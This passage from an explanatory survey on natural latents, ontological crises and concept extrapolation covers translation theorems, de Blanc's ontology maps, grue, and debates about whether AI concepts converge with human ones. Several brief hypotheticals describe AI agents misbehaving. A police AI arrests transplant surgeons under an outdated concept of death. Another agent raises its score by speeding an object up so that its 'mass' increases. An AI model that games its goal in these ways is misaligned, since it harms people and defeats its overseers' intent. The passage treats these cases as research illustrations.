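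| Number of intervals | Uncertainty beforehand | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.04 bits | 2.9 bits |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.96 bits |
| 20 | 4.3 bits | 0.64 bits | 0.39 bits |

Narrower intervals explain more of what the batches share, but they are harder to identify from one batch. With 20 intervals, the theorem guarantees that any exact mediator Bob might use leaves at most about 1.3 of the 4.3 bits undetermined. So the bias is only approximately a natural latent, and how well it translates depends on how precisely Alice needs to know it.

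Longer batches do not entirely remove the problem. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) uses a less strict measure of redundancy, which is how much the second observation adds about the latent once the first is known. When the latent is the exact bias, a second batch doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds half a bit, however long the batches are. The post also shows that for two normally distributed observations, no latent can bring all the errors below a certain floor. This floor approaches about a fifth of a bit as the observations become nearly identical, which is a small loss for a concept that carries many bits.

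The less strict measure lets a latent contain random noise that neither observation reveals. In *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, Lorell (2026) proved that if some latent has a given total error by this measure, then some variable computed from the observations has at most 1,771 times that error by the strict one. A computer checked the proof, and contributors soon reduced the factor to 96. With that factor, a total error of 0.01 bits by the less strict measure only guarantees a strict error of at most 0.96 bits, but numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2. The coin example is consistent with this, since the exact bias has a total error of 1 bit by the less strict measure and the version with ten intervals has about 1.6 bits by the strict one.

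### What the agents must already agree on

The theorem applies only to the distribution on which Alice and Bob agree. In the photographs where cows always stand on grass and camels on sand, let X₁ be the part of a picture that shows the animal and X₂ the part that shows the background. The variable "cow with grass, or camel with sand" is redundant, because either part reveals it. If the remaining details of the animal and the background are unrelated, the variable also mediates between the two parts, so it is an exact natural latent.

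Every agent that predicts these photographs correctly and explains the link between their two parts must therefore have this concept in some form. But in a picture of a cow on sand, the animal indicates one value and the background indicates the other. The latent has no value there, and two agents whose concepts translate perfectly on familiar pictures could resolve the conflict differently. The theorem can therefore show that agents share a concept without showing that they would apply it the same way to novel cases.

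The guarantee can also fail when the agents' predictions differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a cable that carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is nearly certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is very small compared with the million bits in the message.

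Both agents have almost perfect natural latents, with errors of about a billionth of a bit. But Alice's latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the two ends of the cable share no information. A small relative error in the agreement between predictions can therefore leave a million bits untranslatable, even though small errors in mediation and redundancy have limited effect.

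It is debatable whether this is a defect. A single message would bring Alice and Bob into agreement, on Bob's view if it is garbled and on Alice's if it is copied faithfully. One reader of the post compares this to a short scientific paper whose decisive experiment changes how researchers divide up their subject. Concepts ought to change after such evidence. The construction also requires a disagreement of at least several bits, so it does not show what happens when predictions are almost identical.

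The post offers a partial fix: each agent builds its latent by resampling each observation given the others. Alice and Bob would still disagree about the likely values of their latents, but would agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. A further extension, *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, shows that if a latent over a weighted average of several distributions stays natural however the weights change, it is approximately natural for each distribution separately. An agent unsure which of two theories is right could therefore look for concepts that stay natural at every weighting. Neither latent in the cable example would pass this test.

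### Water before and after chemistry

Suppose a barrel holds a pure liquid, either water or alcohol. An early chemist measures the boiling and freezing points of one sample from the top (X₁) and another from the bottom (X₂). The chemist's latent is the kind of liquid. The chemist can identify it from either sample, and given the kind, the small measurement errors in the two samples are unrelated. "Water or alcohol" is therefore a natural latent.

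A later chemist explains the same measurements by the molecules in the barrel. If the two chemists assign the same probabilities to the measurements, the molecule must determine the kind of liquid, with H₂O mapped to "water". This is the sort of map φ that de Blanc's agent needs in an ontological crisis, because it turns a goal about kinds of liquid into one about molecules. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents in this way to make their concepts compatible with theories nobody has thought of yet.

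However, the discovery that water is H₂O also changed some predictions. An early chemist who regards water as an element thinks an electric current will almost certainly not split a sample into hydrogen and oxygen. If X₁ and X₂ include that test, the chemists no longer agree and the theorem does not apply. They can restore agreement by leaving the test out, since X₁ and X₂ need not cover everything the agents can observe. But before the discovery, nobody knows which tests to leave out. The early chemist can check that a concept is natural under the current theory, but not whether later discoveries will change the theory's predictions.

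The map also covers only the molecules that can occur under the shared distribution. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, freezes at about 3.8 °C instead of 0 °C. If the chemists' shared distribution gives a barrel of heavy water zero probability, one map could label it "water" and another "not water", and both would satisfy the theorem.

### A version without shared probabilities

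*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces the shared probabilities with shared data. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised learner that favours short programs that reproduce what it has observed. The observations are now strings of bits, x₁ to xₙ, and the two conditions concern the lengths of descriptions:

- **Mediation.** The latent, together with a separate remainder for each string, is within ε bits of the shortest description of all the strings.
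- **Redundancy.** For each string, the latent with some remainder is within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that string alone.

Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(y | x) for the length of the shortest one that outputs y when given x. If Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, then

K(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

where x stands for all the strings together and O(…) hides a constant factor. A short program can therefore compute Alice's latent from Bob's.

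In the example that gives the post its title, a customer points to an unfamiliar drink and orders one of those. The order would go wrong if the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender sorted them by alcohol content. But if the drinks can be grouped so that each group has a natural latent and drinks in different groups share no information, only one such grouping is possible, so two inductors that look for it will find the same one. The customer then gets the expected drink without either person explaining a category to the other.

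In a reply to readers, *Natural Latents* describes this version as robust where the original is not. But this version has its own demanding assumptions: both inductors must see the same strings and measure length on the same reference computer. Also, no algorithm can find the shortest description in general.

Discoveries can also weaken this version of the guarantee if they explain the existing data much better, although changed predictions about future experiments don't weaken it. Suppose modern chemistry lets us describe one sample's old boiling and freezing records in 1,000 fewer bits than the early chemist's best description. The early chemist's description was then at least 1,000 bits longer than the shortest one, so ε′ is at least 1,000 and the limit on the translating program is correspondingly loose.

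### Tests on trained networks

No published experiment seems to have measured both conditions in trained networks and then checked whether the latents translate. The closest is Wentworth and Lorell's attempt in late 2023 and early 2024 to build an image editor from natural latents inside an image-generating network. They hoped it would allow edits such as moving one person's head. After three to four months it did not work very well, and they learned little from it. They had deliberately tried the quickest methods first, so the failure is weak evidence against the theorem.

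In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth says that how networks represent structure in the world is still a wide open question. Natural latents specify which information has to pass between distant parts of a system, but not how a network stores it. In replies to readers, the authors also warn against applying the theory directly to language models.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* suggests that as two observers' views of an object overlap less, their best shared concept should lose whole features one at a time, such as colour and then shape, instead of gradually becoming vaguer. Researchers could test this prediction, but the experiment would bear on novel inputs only if it also fitted a translation between two networks on familiar data and then measured how well the translation works after the data shifts.

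## Carrying a concept into a changed picture of the world

Premise 4 treats an ontological crisis as one more kind of novel input. If that is right, whatever keeps models in agreement about a cow in the desert should also keep them in agreement after a change in physics. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2016) suggested in the note *[Stub] Ontological crisis = out of environment behaviour?* that ontological crises and behaviour outside the training environment might be the same problem. An agent's learned behaviour depends on regular features of its surroundings. It can lose those features by moving to a new environment, or by discovering that they were never what it took them to be. In both cases, Armstrong wrote, the error may be an imperfect extrapolation from partial training data.

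### From a repainted car to new physics

Armstrong later called the general task concept extrapolation. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a continuum from questions with obvious answers, such as whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, to changes of ontology, where it may not be clear what to do at all.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, explains what these cases have in common. It argues that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together, and that problems start when they no longer do. For example, one medical classifier seemed to detect collapsed lungs until researchers found that it was detecting chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. It was therefore useless for patients who had not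 yet been treated.

Near the easy end of the continuum, agreement on familiar cases can provably guarantee agreement on new ones. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) considers models that assign probabilities to a concept's values according to which of m attributes are present. In one case, the attributes' effects on the log-probabilities add up, except that some pairs of attributes also have a joint effect. Under further technical assumptions, two such models that are equivalent on every single attribute, every pair and the case with no attributes are equivalent on all 2ᵐ combinations. With ten attributes, this means that equivalence on 56 combinations guarantees equivalence on all 1,024.

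Three attributes are enough to see why. Let L(S) be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two values of the concept when the attributes in S are present. If only pairs interact, then

L(ABC) = L(AB) + L(AC) + L(BC) − L(A) − L(B) − L(C) + L(none)

Two models that match on every term to the right of the equals sign must also match on the new combination, provided the three attributes together have no effect beyond what the pairs account for. This guarantee does not cover attributes that were not on the list, and a new ontology usually introduces some.

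### The same facts but a different goal

Most experiments on distribution shift test a model that has finished learning, but an agent in an ontological crisis is still learning, and something it learned caused the crisis. Two agents could therefore start with different guesses about an unfamiliar world, see enough evidence to adopt the same new ontology, and still carry an old concept into it differently.

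Franklin and colleagues' main example is death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always went together. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart or replace it. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons because it counts each stopped heart as a death.

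In de Blanc's terms, the old ontology O₀ has two states, alive and dead, and the utility function U gives them 1 and 0. The new ontology O₁ describes the heart and the brain separately, so it has four states. An agent needs a map φ from the new states to the old ones, and at least two maps are reasonable:

| State in the new ontology | Score if φ goes by the heart | Score if φ goes by the brain |
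|---|---|---|
| Heart beating, brain working | 1 | 1 |
| Heart stopped for surgery, brain working | 0 | 1 |
| Heart beating, brain dead | 1 | 0 |
| Heart stopped, brain dead | 0 | 0 |

The pattern is the same as for classifiers A and B, which supports Armstrong's suggestion. But the two agents here may agree about every measurement and prediction, including that the transplant patient will be walking about the next day, and disagree only about whether the surgeon has killed someone. A labelled photograph can show that classifier B is wrong about a desert cow, but no further medical observation can show that one of these maps is wrong, so someone has to say what the goal was for.

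A good reply in defense of premise 4 is that the evidence for a new ontology often supplies the map as well. Special relativity changed which velocities are possible, but it also specified how to combine them. Two velocities u and v in the same direction add up to (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds this is almost exactly u + v, so a goal about the speed of a train still applies. Heart surgery showed that the heart can stop while the brain survives, but it supplied no similar formula for working out which of the two people had cared about.

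### How de Blanc's map chooses

De Blanc proposes a way to compute φ for simple ontologies. Each ontology is a machine with a finite number of hidden states. The agent's actions move the machine between states, and each state produces sensor readings with certain probabilities. A good map lets one machine simulate the other. To test a map, the agent translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts the result of an action there, translates the prediction back, and compares it with a prediction made directly in the new ontology. It makes the same comparison for sensor readings, then repeats both in the other direction. The best map minimizes the sum of the mismatches, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergences.

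De Blanc tried this on the corridor that turns out to have five locations instead of four. The program started with random maps and improved them step by step. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle location was about equally likely to match either of the old middle two. The right-hand end therefore kept its score of 1 and every other location scored 0, as intuition suggests. The agent's sensors help with the matching because they detect when it has reached an end.

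Goals about the middle of the corridor translate less clearly. If the agent had wanted to stand at the second location from the left, the same map would give a score of 1 to the new second location and about 0.5 to the third. The agent would treat standing at the third location as half a success, although its original goal did not allow for partial success.

Even agents that use this method could end up with different maps. De Blanc's program found several solutions that small changes could not improve, so the result can depend on the starting point, much as it can depend on the seed in training. The result also depends on how the total weights each kind of mismatch. Suppose a map classifies the transplant patient as dead. The old model then wrongly predicts that the patient will not recover, which is a mismatch in state changes. If the map classifies the patient as alive, the old model wrongly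 predicts a heartbeat, which is a mismatch in sensor readings. The total includes a separate term for state changes under each available action, but only one for sensor readings. Other things being equal, an agent with more possible actions would therefore be more likely to classify the patient as alive, even though the number of actions seems irrelevant to that question. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies, and offers it as a starting point.

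Two maps can also preserve the order of the old outcomes but lead to different choices. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line with positions 0 to 9, and scores each position by its number. It then discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones, so the line has positions 0 to 99. A sharp map assigns position 45 to the old position 4, which scores 4. A gradual map treats it as halfway between the old positions 4 and 5 and scores it 4.5. Now suppose the agent must choose between position 45 and a coin flip between positions 40 and 50. An agent with the sharp map prefers the coin flip, because it values the flip at 4.5 and position 45 at 4. An agent with the gradual map values both at 4.5 and is indifferent.

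### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that past cases alone never settle how a concept extends to new ones. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who expects all emeralds to be green and someone who expects them all to be grue therefore agree about every emerald examined so far, but they disagree about whether one dug up in 2030 will be green or blue.

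As a puzzle about prediction, this is resolved when the date arrives and both people see that the new emerald is green. Seeing the stones does not resolve a difference in goals. Suppose one robot collects green stones and another collects grue ones. Until 2030 they pick up the same stones. Afterwards they still agree about the colour of every stone they find, but the second robot leaves the new emeralds and picks up sapphires. Its observations give it no reason to change, because it has made no factual error.

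Goodman's answer to the puzzle was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning people have used it in many more past predictions. Armstrong gives a similar answer for goals. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that the Bitcoin blockchain grows longer almost every day, so almost every day is new in at least one respect. His wish for a high bank balance could then be extended to mean a high balance until the blockchain reaches some length and a low one after that. Armstrong replied that an agent should ignore such flips unless there is evidence for them. Someone who wanted the balance to fall on a certain date would probably have left some trace, such as a plan to cash out.

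This is a reasonable answer, and it gives premise 4 some support. Agents that all dislike unexplained exceptions will discard grue, even if many grue-like rules fit their data. But what counts as an unexplained exception depends on which changes seem relevant, and Armstrong relies on human judgment to decide that.

### The islanders and the first aeroplane

Some concepts can be extended to new cases in two ways, neither of which contains a strange exception. A good example comes from Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982). *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman, 1999) gives a version in which the Druids, who live on an isolated island, use the word "ave" for everything that flies. Every bird on the island can fly, and nothing else there does. The Druids believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. As many of their beliefs fit the meaning "bird"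 as fit the meaning "flying thing".

One day an aeroplane arrives. If an islander called Edwin first sees it in the air, he calls it an ave, since it flies. When it lands, he discovers that not all aves are alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he says it is not an ave, since it isn't alive. When it takes off, he discovers that aves are not the only things that fly. In both cases, Edwin thinks he is using the word as he always has.

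Edwin ends up knowing the same facts about the aeroplane in both stories. The order in which an ideal Bayesian reasoner sees evidence doesn't affect its final beliefs, but here the order changes Edwin's concept. Two identical robots with the goal of protecting aves could therefore agree on every case on the old island and hold identical theories of flight afterwards. But if one first saw an aeroplane in the sky and the other first saw one on the ground, only the first robot would guard aeroplanes.

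Jackman also gives a real case, in which naturalists around 1820 introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra native to Kenya. They later gave another name to a visibly different zebra from what is now Zimbabwe, then discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and blend gradually into each other. Jackman argues that if naturalists had explored the Zambezi earlier, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. The sentence "Grant's zebra has striped feet" would then have been false, because the zebras in Zimbabwe do not have striped feet.

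Jackman concludes that later usage helps to determine what a word meant all along. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that this requires Edwin to have held a standing belief about aves that already covered events that had not happened. The paper also doubts the story, since Edwin might stop calling the aeroplane an ave once he sees that it is not alive. On either view, someone who wants to predict an agent's behaviour faces much the same problem, because the islanders' earlier use of the word would not have revealed what they were going to say about aeroplanes.

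### Concepts with one heir and concepts with several

How often a concept can be extended in more than one way is partly an empirical question. Armstrong told AXRP that some old concepts have one real successor and others have several. The everyday notion of temperature has at least two, the physical quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics, although the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink still holds.

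Armstrong considers physics the easy case because its older concepts turned out to approximate simple underlying ones. Human values probably do not approximate any single well-defined function, but they can still be extended successfully. Armstrong's favourite example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The concept of human rights has also been fairly easy to extend, though partly because there is a clear line between humans and other animals. Extending it would be harder if many Neanderthals were still alive.

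Armstrong wants an agent to produce several candidate extensions of its goal when its model of the world changes, as methods such as ACE do for classifiers. The agent can tell from the new model which candidates matter, but it still has to choose between them. For example, suppose each training image shows either two handwritten zeros, one above the other, or two handwritten ones arranged the same way. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would also be enough to sort the images. If the agent then meets images with a zero above a one, it has to tell the top digit apart from the bottom digit. If it meets images in which the left and right halves of a digit do not match, it has to consider other features. Similarly, heart surgery shows that a concept of death has to distinguish the heart from the brain.

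An agent can compromise between candidate goals instead of choosing one. Armstrong suggests, for example, adding the logarithms of the scores that the goals give to each outcome. Suppose two candidates give one outcome scores of 100 and 1, and another outcome scores of 40 and 40. The first outcome has the higher plain sum, 101 against 80, but the second, which is good by both standards, has the higher sum of logarithms, about 7.4 against 4.6. Agents that used this rule might act alike even if none knew which candidate was right, provided they had the same list of candidates and the same scales. But Armstrong calls the method a placeholder and accepts that it does not really work when two candidates are exact opposites, as in Filan's bank-balance example.

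### Whether a strong AI would have human concepts

The broader disagreement is about how many human concepts would have a recognisable counterpart in the ontology of a very capable AI. John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, expects most of them to translate, and the natural latents theorem gives conditions under which a translation must exist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, expects the AI's concepts to be much more alien. The disagreement is smallest for concepts used only to predict the natural world, such as "electron", and greatest for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. Whether a proof is easy to understand, for example, depends on the reader as well as the proof. Yudkowsky regards human values as heavily reflective, so an AI could predict the physical world extremely well without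 sorting outcomes into good and bad as people do.

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, takes an intermediate position in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026). Kulveit accepts that learners under similar pressures converge, but thinks the result can depend on their architecture and can fail under strong optimisation. The essay's main evidence is the image classifier that mistakes an altered apple for a toaster. Its agreement with people also fails when nobody is trying to fool it. If a program adjusts an image until the classifier rates it as apple-like as possible, the image diverges from what a person means by an apple. The classifiers that Fort and colleagues trained to be consistent across resolutions came much closer to human concepts.

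Kulveit is mainly concerned with moral concepts. Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model, led some people to believe that training can find a general and possibly natural concept of goodness. If they are right, it would be safer to hand decisions over to such systems. If the concept is shared only under present training conditions, it could match the human one in a very large number of cases and still diverge from it once a powerful system optimises for it, as happens with reward models on a smaller scale. Kulveit does not claim to know which is true.

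Several readers questioned the distinction between convergent and natural concepts. One compared it to the evolution of wings, which appear in many lineages because the laws of physics allow only certain ways to fly, so the convergence and the laws are aspects of one phenomenon. Another was sympathetic to natural abstractions but guessed that "good" is not among them. A third pointed out that human moral instincts evolved in primates living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and that intelligent insects with a different social structure might not share the resulting idea of goodness. Someone else replied that instincts and concepts are separate, since humans have concepts of both selfishness and altruism without being completely selfish or completely altruistic. By the same reasoning, an AI could understand the human concept of goodness without wanting to act on it.

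Another exchange concerned how similarity depends on the choice of variables. Colours that are close together when described by their red, green and blue components may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If concepts are clusters of similar things, they also depend on the variables, and a new ontology may come with new ones. A defender of natural abstractions answered with the example of a scatter of dots drawn from two groups and then smoothly distorted until no clusters were visible. The two groups could still be recovered, because the shortest description of the dots still includes them. A concept can therefore survive changes of variables that lose little or no information, but an ontological crisis can lose more.

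*An Ontology of Representations* uses the history of physics to argue against convergence. Under Galileo's law, objects near the Earth's surface fall with constant acceleration, but in Newton's theory the acceleration varies with distance from the Earth's centre. Newton's theory therefore implies only an approximation of Galileo's law. The post also argues that Newtonian mass has no exact counterpart in relativity. Newtonian mass does not depend on the observer's motion, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. Relativistic mass depends on the observer's motion. Rest mass does not, but its role in the theory differs from that of Newtonian mass.

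Armstrong, by contrast, used inertial mass as an example of a concept with essentially one successor. At everyday speeds the two candidates, rest mass and relativistic mass, are almost equal, so the choice between them hardly matters. But at 60% of the speed of light, an object with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. An agent with the goal of increasing an object's mass could succeed just by speeding it up if mass meant relativistic mass, but would achieve nothing if it meant rest mass. The history of physics is therefore somewhat reassuring about goals that stay within familiar conditions, but much less so about an agent powerful enough to leave those conditions, especially if leaving them raises its score.

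### Observations that would separate the positions

The positions overlap, and all of them are compatible with the convergence that researchers have already measured. They lead to different expectations about tests like these:

| Test | What the positions suggest |
|---|---|
| Look inside a very capable AI for matches to "electron" and to reflective human concepts such as values | Wentworth expects most human concepts to have a match; Yudkowsky expects the reflective ones to lack one |
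| Train networks with very different architectures and objectives on the same data | The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts broadly the same concepts; Kulveit expects some to depend on the design |
| Optimise hard for an AI's version of a concept, then ask people whether the result still fits theirs | A match would favour natural concepts; Kulveit fears a mismatch |
| Train a model only on data from another physical scale, such as quantum simulations | *An Ontology of Representations* suggests that its concepts might not translate into everyday ones |

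The image classifiers provide some evidence on the second and third tests. It favours Kulveit, because the match with human concepts depended on the classifier's design and ordinary classifiers failed under optimisation, but it concerns objects in photographs, not values. One of Kulveit's readers proposed a simpler experiment in which researchers train one network on another's answers and check whether the two then generalise in the same way. Researchers could extend this to a change of ontology by giving both networks a new set of variables and comparing how they apply the old labels.

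The nearest existing experiment comes from physics. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did well. They then adapted it to new tasks, such as predicting the gravitational force on a planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have adapted easily, because the same law determines both the force and the orbit. But the formula that best described its force predictions was not Newton's, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. The researchers concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb for its original task.

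The result shows that a model can predict accurately without learning the concept a physicist would carry over to the next problem. Astronomers were once in a similar position, since Kepler's laws described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them by a force. Two models that had learned only to predict orbits could agree about every planet without sharing a concept of force that they could use in a new theory. The model tested was small and trained on a narrow range of data, so the result does not show that larger systems lack such concepts.
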